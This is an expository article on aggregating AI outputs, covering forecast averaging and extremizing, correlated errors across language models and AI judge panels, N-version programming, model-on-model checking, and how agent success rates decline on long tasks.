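Researchers usually grade probability forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities doesn't score zero, since forecasting 30% for an event with a 30% chance has an expected score of 0.21. Differences between good forecasters therefore look small.

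In 2023, GPT-4 on its own did not significantly beat a constant forecast of 50% in a live tournament. A year later, a study of the "silicon crowd" combined forecasts from 12 models and compared them with those of 925 people over a three-month tournament. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), the two crowds' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable. *ForecastBench* (2024) also included a small crowd, which combined nine forecasts from three models given three prompts each. The temperature was zero, so differences between the forecasts had to come from the models and prompts.

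Later systems mostly run one model many times. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which ten agents independently search the news and each give a probability. The table shows how different ways of combining these forecasts scored on 498 ForecastBench questions. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

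| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picks the best of ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| A model reads ten forecasts and gives its own | 0.1168 |
| Mean of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten forecasts | 0.1138 |
| A supervisor model investigates disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with a final statistical correction | 0.1076 |
| Median of the superforecasters | 0.1110 |

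By the formula for squared error, averaging ten runs instead of using one removes nine tenths of σ². The drop from 0.1182 to 0.1140 therefore implies that σ is about 0.07, so repeated forecasts of the same event typically differed from their average by about 7 percentage points. Averaging infinitely many runs would have scored about 0.1135, hardly better than ten.

Asking a model to choose among the forecasts did worse than taking their mean. When Alur and colleagues read the reasoning, they found that the model gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor that beat the mean had a narrower job. It looked for points on which the ten agents disagreed, such as how often similar events had happened in the past, and searched for evidence on them. The system used the supervisor's revised forecast only if the supervisor was highly confident in the change, and otherwise kept the mean.

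The agents made these forecasts after the events had happened, so a search could reveal the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that this affected about 1.65% of search results. Replacing the suspicious forecasts with 50% changed the score by less than 0.001.

Averaging still helps newer models. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 access to a news search and tested it on 1,587 later ForecastBench questions. Averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score by 6.57%, from about 0.152 to 0.142. By the same calculation as before, repeated forecasts typically differed from their average by about 10 percentage points.

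Spending the extra runs on related questions gave a larger improvement, of 9.3%. When asked separately, a model might give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, because any win by five points is also a win by at least one. The method generates related questions, gets a forecast and an explanation for each, and uses a small trained model to reconcile them. Without the explanations, the improvement was only 2.67%. A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but the explanations are needed to tell which to change.

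### Medians, means and bolder forecasts

The median of several forecasts is less affected by outliers than the mean. If five forecasts are 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 60%, the mean is about 17% and the median is 7%. The median is better if the fifth forecaster misread the question, but worse if that forecaster is the only one who has seen today's news.

The median of people's forecasts tends to be more accurate than the mean. On the 498 questions, Alur and colleagues report that the general public's median forecast scored 0.1450 and its mean 0.1586, where lower is better. The gap was much smaller for superforecasters, who presumably misread fewer questions (0.1110 against 0.1123), and there was almost no gap for ten runs of the AI system. The choice between median and mean therefore matters little unless some forecasts are wildly off.

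Both kinds of average tend to be too cautious when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and arrive at 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. Forecasters correct for this by extremizing, which means pushing the average towards 0 or 1. A common formula multiplies the average of the log odds by a constant *d* greater than 1:

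log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = (*d*/*k*) Σ log[*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)],

where *p*ᵢ is the forecast from run *i* and *P* is the combined forecast. Alur and colleagues set *d* to √3, about 1.73, a value proposed in earlier theoretical work. This turns 70% into 81% and 95% into 99.4%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

Runs of one model often find much the same evidence, so the example of the two people fits them less well. Alur and colleagues also support extremizing because language models hedge. A model may forecast 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%, which the researchers suspect comes from training on human feedback. Averaging doesn't remove this systematic error, but a formula can partly correct it because its direction is known. In the researchers' system, the correction lowered the score from 0.1125 to 0.1076, a slightly bigger improvement than averaging ten runs gave.

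Extremizing makes forecasts worse when the average is on the wrong side of 50%, or when the forecasts are already extreme enough. Alur and colleagues used Platt scaling, a general method for adjusting probabilities that can extremize them. When they fitted its settings to a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, worse than with the fixed value of √3. In later tests by Yuan and colleagues, Platt scaling made GPT-5.1's forecasts 1.68% worse, so a correction that worked for one model needs to be tested again on the next.

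### How the best systems compare with people

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several models and has another model analyze their reasoning. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. He is less sure how well they handle other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

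The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. It compares them with newer AI systems by statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledges grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with people's performance at one point in time. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' services.

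Tournaments in which people and AI systems forecast the same new questions avoid this problem. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs one between AI bots and professional forecasters. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. A team of ten leading bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, a difference far too small to separate from chance. Individually, people still did better, and four of the ten professionals outscored every bot.

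The same tournament shows that adding bots to a crowd can make its forecasts worse. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 in the summer, meaning that the probability they gave the actual outcome was typically about 11% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals'. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyzes the spring tournament, where the best bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did steadily worse until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. Adding weak bots reduces random error a little further but introduces new systematic errors. The organizers had ranked the bots on separate questions, and a user who wants to choose a good team needs a similar record of past forecasts.

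Prediction markets, where people bet on events, are a harder standard because a market price already combines many forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench entries that had received a market price with each question. By August 2026, 442 of them had scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and none had clearly beaten it. But averaging the price with a less accurate forecast can still improve it. On 1,610 questions from an active market, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the market, scored 0.106.

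## When errors are shared between attempts, models and tasks

Voting and averaging remove errors that vary from one answer to the next, but not errors that recur. Attempts by one model share its training, the prompt and the difficulty of the task. Different models share much of their training data and many training methods, so a second model may repeat the first one's mistake. When different tasks are done with the same tool, a single flaw in it can spoil all of them.

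### One flaw in a thousand invoices

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to enter 1,000 invoices a month into its accounts, and the tool gets 2% of them wrong. If the errors are independent, the expected number of errors a month is 20 and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4. Almost every month would then have between 10 and 30 errors.

Now suppose the tool makes no errors in a normal month, but each month has a 2% chance of a flaw that affects every invoice, such as an update that makes the tool record prices without tax. In 98 months out of 100 there are no errors, and in the other two there are 1,000. The average is still 20 a month, but the standard deviation is

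√(0.98 × 20² + 0.02 × 980²) = 140.

If errors are independent, processing 10,000 invoices a month instead of 1,000 cuts the standard deviation of the monthly error rate from 0.44 to 0.14 percentage points. With the shared flaw, it stays at 14 points, because the invoices in a month are either all right or all wrong. The company also has a 78% chance of getting through its first year without an error, and would then probably conclude, wrongly, that the tool is perfect.

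A shared flaw is easier to catch than scattered errors, though. If someone checks 20 invoices before the company pays any of them, a flaw that affects every invoice will show up on the first one. Even a flaw that affects only a tenth of the invoices has an 88% chance of appearing in the sample. If errors are instead independent and affect 2% of invoices, the checker has a 67% chance of finding none in the sample, and finding one would reveal little about where the others are.

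### How many votes a group is worth

Correlation limits voting in the same way. Let *X*ᵢ be 1 if vote *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each vote is right with probability *p*, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). If the error correlation between any two votes is ρ, their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. *N* votes have *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both directions, and averaging divides the total by *N*²:

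[*Np*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1)ρ*p*(1 − *p*)] / *N*² = *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] / *N*.

The average of *M* independent votes has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*. The two variances are equal when

*M* = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ],

which is the effective number of votes. It approaches 1/ρ as *N* grows.

| Error correlation (ρ) | 3 votes | 9 votes | 30 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 30 | no limit |
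| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Nine votes with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to two independent votes, and at a correlation of 0.3, no number of votes is equivalent to more than 3.3 independent ones. Over many tasks, a much smaller correlation matters too. If errors on the 1,000 invoices had a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of errors would be about 15 instead of 4.

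Repeated attempts at one question are independent draws, yet their errors are correlated across a set of questions, because a failure on one attempt suggests that the question is hard for that model. If *p*ₖ is the success rate on question *k* and *p̄* is the average, Fortuna and Bertalanič give the correlation as

ρ = Var(*p*ₖ) / [*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)].

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 60% and the variance of the success rates is 0.09, so the correlation between attempts, ρ, is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. Unlimited attempts are then equivalent to about 2.7 independent votes, even though repeated attempts at the same question are independent draws.

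Measurements confirm both points. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined repeated answers to Fermi problems and found that, after subtracting the average error on each question, the errors of separate runs were practically independent, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Across whole sets of questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič measured an average ρ of 0.78 between attempts by the same model, so any number of attempts was worth at most about 1.3 independent votes.

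### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority output. The method relies on different programmers making different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. It used 27 versions, written independently from one specification at two universities. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that several failed on the same input substantially more often than they would if their failures were independent. Supporters of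 multiversion programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

When programs rarely fail, even a small correlation between their failures can make joint failures much more common. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on one input in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.01, both fail on about one in a million, 100 times as often. A tester would need to run about three million inputs without a joint failure to rule out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail.

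The other obstacle was cost, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cheap AI-written code has led people to try the method again. There is even less reason to think that versions from a single model are independent than there was for the 27 programs, whose authors were at least educated separately.

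### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. For every pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, where choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33%, and 42% on the other leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%.

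Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two people with separate educations would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. Differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than the comparison with random picking. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

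Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability a model gives to each option as well as its final choice. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a second model becomes less likely to catch the errors that remain.

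Shared errors also affect people who depend on decisions by several organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that ranked the same applicants, each using a randomly chosen model, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been weak candidates, so errors may not explain the whole difference, but an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on another firm's model to rate them correctly.

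When models share errors, a majority vote can score lower than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843.

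Manrique and colleagues attribute the gap to correlated errors, but the weaker models also contributed to it. The 15 models had an average accuracy of 74.6%, and the weakest scored 57.7%. The vote beat the average by almost ten percentage points and did better than 11 of the 15 models, so a user who didn't know which model was best would have gained from using it. The gain wasn't larger because the errors were correlated. With independent errors and the same average accuracy, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

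At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if all 15 had guessed at random among four options, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore little evidence that the models collectively know the answers, as Manrique and colleagues take it to be.

### When every model fails

Voting can't select a right answer that none of the models gave. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often every model was wrong, using 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between each pair predicted only 2.3%. Its prediction was exact for two models but fell further short as Chen added more.

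Correlations between pairs of models' errors don't determine how often the group's majority answer is wrong. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions of four equally common types, and each model is wrong on half of the questions. In the first case, all three models are wrong on one type, and a different single model is wrong on each of the other three. In the second case, no model is wrong on one type, and a different pair is wrong on each of the other three. In both cases, any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, so every correlation is zero. But the majority is right on 75% of the questions in the first case and 25% in the second.

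The effective number of votes has the same weakness, because it depends only on correlations between pairs. It measures how correlation affects the scatter of a vote, but a user who wants to know whether a group can solve a set of tasks is better off counting the tasks that every member fails.

Chen's figure of 5.2% may be too high, because an automatic grader that rejects a correct answer for its format would count against every model and look like a shared error. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6% on these problems, even though the much older Llama 3.1 70B reached 93% on MATH-500 in Iyengar's tests, when a scorer picked the best of 64 attempts.

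On 79 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, there were 10 that no model got right. Multiple choice hides errors that models share, because in a large group at least one model usually guesses correctly. Most office work has no list of options, so agreement rates from multiple-choice tests probably make groups of models look more useful than they are.

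### Panels of AI judges

Companies and researchers increasingly use models to grade other models' work, often with several judges from different developers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on four sets of 1,000 questions. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations fits a short story, and RewardBench asks which of two responses is better. For the first three sets, the right answer was the majority view of 100 people.

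| Question set | Average ρ | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, though Kohli could identify that member only because the answers were known. Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the options or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation on MNLI to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

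All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI questions, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. Judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would almost never all be wrong on the same question.

AI judges also distort comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of an answer key. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Goel and colleagues found that judges favor models similar to themselves, in a study where one judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, graded about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. A company that uses a third model to compare two AI tools therefore needs some tasks with known answers, to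 measure how far the judge overrates or underrates each tool.

### Shared difficulty or shared misconception

Two models may fail on the same question because it is hard, or because both have learned the same falsehood. A stronger model or more time to reason may solve a hard problem, but reasoning from a false belief usually leads back to the same answer. A question may also depend on a fact that no model has, in which case the user has to supply it.

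Kohli tried to separate difficulty from other causes by sorting the MNLI questions into three groups according to how much the 100 people disagreed. Kohli then simulated a panel in which each judge kept its typical error rates within each group but voted independently. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the real panel's shortfall from independent voting, or 13.5% when the questions were sorted into ten groups.

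These percentages depend on how finely difficulty is measured. If every question formed its own group, with its own error rate, difficulty would account for nearly all of the correlation by definition. Disagreement among people is an imperfect guide to what models find hard. Kohli's result shows that difficulty measured this way explains little of the correlation, but the rest isn't necessarily due to misconception.

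Other models' errors can provide a better baseline. If most models fail on a question, it is probably hard for models in general, and a pair's joint failure on it shows nothing special about the pair. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) uses this baseline to study questions about terms with a special local meaning. The paper also invents a vocabulary to make the source of each error easier to identify. Some terms are new words, which have no familiar meaning to mislead the model. Others are common words with a new definition that conflicts with the usual one. The paper's score for predicting errors worked on both new words and terms that kept their usual meaning, so a predictable error doesn't necessarily come from a misleading meaning.

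The direction of errors in numerical answers can also suggest whether models share false beliefs. If models found a Fermi problem hard but shared no false beliefs about it, some would guess too high and others too low. But all ten models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested erred in the same direction on 31.5% of the questions, compared with the 0.2% expected if each model's direction were random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between different models' average errors on each question, after limiting the influence of extreme values.

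A mistake in the answer key can produce the same pattern, since it makes every model appear wrong in the same direction. To remove questions whose reference answers looked implausible, Fortuna and Bertalanič dropped those on which the models' median estimate differed from the reference answer by a factor of more than 1,000. The share of questions on which all the models erred in the same direction then fell to 19.1%. But this filter would also remove questions on which the models really did share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error* instead used an audit of the answer key. Removing the 5.5% of questions that the audit flagged changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%.

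Reading the questions is often the quickest way to find the cause of a shared error. Among the hardest questions in the Colombian test, some depended on a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another concerned a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. On others, the right option was "both" or "none of the above", and the models preferred a concrete alternative. In one question, an option gave a percentage in words that didn't match its figure. Only the preference for concrete alternatives looks like a shared bias. Better prompts could supply the missing documents, and the mismatched percentage was the examiners' mistake.

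### Choosing dissimilar models

Using different models to avoid shared errors has produced only small measured gains. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to tell which models differ in useful ways. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much a file compressor shortened two models' responses when it processed them together. Responses that share patterns compress well together. They corrected for length and the mix of characters by repeating the measurement with the characters scrambled.

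One study compared the most dissimilar groups of five models with other groups of equal accuracy on ten unrelated sets of questions. Under majority vote, the dissimilar groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the other groups, and 72.4 right answers, compared with 71.6. The remaining questions had no majority. When four of the five models had to agree, the dissimilar groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered.

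Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, chose models by how much information each one's answers added to the others'. On yes-or-no medical questions, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model was wrong about 17% of the time, so using five models instead of one prevented less than one error per 100 questions. A method that put more emphasis on avoiding overlap included weak models and had an error rate of about 17.3%.

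They also prove a limit for a simple statistical model of shared difficulty. Each model's performance on a question is the sum of a component that all the models share and a component of its own. If every model is right with probability *A*, and the performances of any two models have a correlation of *r*, then even unlimited models combined in the best possible way have an error rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *A*) / √*r*),

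where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than *x* standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With an accuracy of 80% and an *r* of 0.55, the average on the medical questions, the limit is about 13%. This *r* describes the underlying performance and is higher than the ρ between right and wrong answers. Chen reports that confusing the two made an excess of shared failures look 32 times as large as predicted, when the correct ratio was 2.5.

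Mixing models works best when they are about equally accurate. On one hard set of questions, Chen found that a vote among three different models of similar accuracy beat three attempts by the best of them by an average of 2.7 percentage points. But across all possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a vote scored an average of 10 points below the group's best member on the same questions, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one.

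Combining models helps more with numerical estimates than with questions that have definite answers. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar size on Fermi problems, the typical error was 1.45 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 28), compared with 1.80 (a factor of about 63) for the best model alone. On questions with definite answers, a vote among the same five models scored 2.5 points below the best one.

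### A second model as a check

When one model checks another's work, the dangerous case is a false claim that both accept. If the two models accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both accept one as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Suppose two models check claims, each accepts 30% of false ones, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Then 16.6% of false claims get past both models. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5%, whereas keeping ρ at 0.36 and using models that each accept only 20% of false claims reduces it to 9.8%. Improving the models' accuracy can therefore help more than making their errors less correlated.

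Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 open-weight models on five sets of claims. They used simple classifiers called probes to judge each claim from the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

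They also describe a check that needs no answer key. For example, the user asks each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if two models both do so, they share an error. In different tests, this check revealed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors. It can't detect the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, as a model with a firm misconception would.

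### Different information and different checks

If models fail because they lack a fact, giving them the relevant documents should help more than adding models. Manrique and colleagues recommend this but did not measure it, because none of their models could search or read the law. They cite earlier American research in which commercial legal tools that retrieve documents still gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time. Documents can also cause shared errors. If five models read the same outdated statute, they can all give the same wrong answer, so their agreement shows only that they read the statute correctly.

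Changing what the check examines has produced a larger gain than most changes to the group of models. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange several solutions to a problem in a tree, where solutions share a branch as long as their reasoning matches. Where they diverge, an auditor model compares the next few steps on each branch and chooses the one whose reasoning is better supported, rather than the one most solutions took.

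The auditor was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote, averaged over four ways of organising the agents and four sets of questions. Asking a model to judge the complete solutions did no better than voting. On grade-school problems where the majority was wrong but a minority had the right answer, the auditor chose correctly 65% of the time. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on problems with known answers. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models may gain less. The method can't help when every solution contains the same mistake.

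Running a program or checking a proof in Lean is a bigger change, because neither depends on a model's judgment. But if the same model wrote both the program and its tests, the tests can contain the same mistake as the program.

### Human review

People make different mistakes from models, but there is little direct evidence on how much human review adds. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sets with human answers, roughly twice as many as the nine models are worth. The comparison favors people because it treats the majority view of the same annotators as the right answer, so a misconception that most of them shared would count as correct. People who work separately also make the same mistakes, as the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. A company would need to know how often its reviewers miss the errors that its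 models miss, which neither study measured.

Reviewers' time is limited, so many companies will want to send them only the questions on which models disagree. In Kohli's results for MNLI, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 questions, and the majority was wrong on about 251 of those. Reviewing all 681 would cover 90% of the panel's errors but would mean checking two thirds of the questions. The other 29 errors were among the unanimous answers, and nothing distinguished them from the 290 that were right. Reviewers can estimate how common such errors are by checking a random sample of the unanimous answers. A sample of 50 would contain about four or five errors.

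## Correcting errors during long tasks

A check at the end of a long task comes late, because one early mistake may already have spoiled everything after it. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time and nobody repairs errors, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For 500 steps, it is 0.7%. To finish 100 steps correctly nine times out of ten, a tool can fail on no more than about one step in 950.

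### The half-life of an AI agent

The philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to time instead of steps in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). His model measures a task's length by how long a person would need to complete it, and assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

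The agent has a success rate of *p* on tasks that are ln *p* / ln 0.5 times as long as its half-life. With a half-life of one hour, that gives 19 minutes for 80%, 9 minutes for 90% and 52 seconds for 99%. Tasks must therefore be about 70 times shorter for a 99% success rate than for 50%. When Ord wrote, the half-life of the best agents was doubling every seven months. At that pace, agents would reach a 99% success rate on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%.

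We would expect a constant failure rate if an agent must get many subtasks right and rarely recovers from a mistake. People's success rates in the same data fall more slowly as tasks get longer. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at repairing earlier failures, although a mixture of more and less able people would produce the same pattern.

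### Testing the half-life against measured horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes the standard measurements on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each agent, METR fits a curve relating the success rate on more than a hundred software tasks to the logarithm of the time a human expert needs. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

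A constant failure rate implies that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but the measured ratios are larger. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a factor of 4, which Ord considered within the margin of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a factor of 4 to 6 across models. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reports horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of 5.5.

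The two estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, which differ by a factor of 14, but they are much less certain. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its tasks are too short. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

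Differences between tasks of the same length can explain much of the gap. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed all six times on fewer than 2% of them.

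Mixing easy and hard tasks widens the gap between the task lengths at which an agent succeeds 80% and 50% of the time, even if the failure rate is constant within each task. If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half, its overall success rate is 80% at 38 minutes and 50% at 2.6 hours, a factor of 4.1. If instead 15% of tasks are impossible at any length and the others share one half-life, the factor is nearly 9.

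According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord has since concluded that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the horizon curves can't establish this either. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5, the same curve can come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, depending on how much the tasks differ. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. An anonymous paper that Zhao cites used them to estimate that the failure rate rises during METR's tasks, but the estimate assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task.

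Human time is also an imperfect measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the time they take humans increases, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes. The type of work matters too. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

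In research at AI companies, agents may be reliable only on very short tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with an extrapolated 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, of 26.7 hours. The comparison implies an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work. If the success rate had a constant half-life and was 46% at three hours, the 80% horizon would be 52 minutes. Impossible or badly described tasks could explain part of the difference between 12 and 52 minutes, since making them shorter doesn't make them solvable.

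### Do errors really compound exponentially?

Arbuzov and colleagues reject the exponential argument as applied to the tokens that a model writes. They argue that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. In their formula, a text with *k* key tokens out of *n* is correct with probability

(1 − *e*₁)ᵏ (1 − *e*₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where *e*₁ is the error rate on key tokens and *e*₂, the rate on the others, is close to zero. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key and the model gets 1% of those wrong, the text is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate.

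That is a large improvement, but if key tokens remain 9% of the text, the decline is still exponential, only about 11 times slower. For the decline to be slower than exponential, the number of key tokens must grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues expect this but have not measured it, and they acknowledge that they fitted no curves. Their argument also doesn't show what the decline looks like across the steps of a task, each of which may contain several key tokens.

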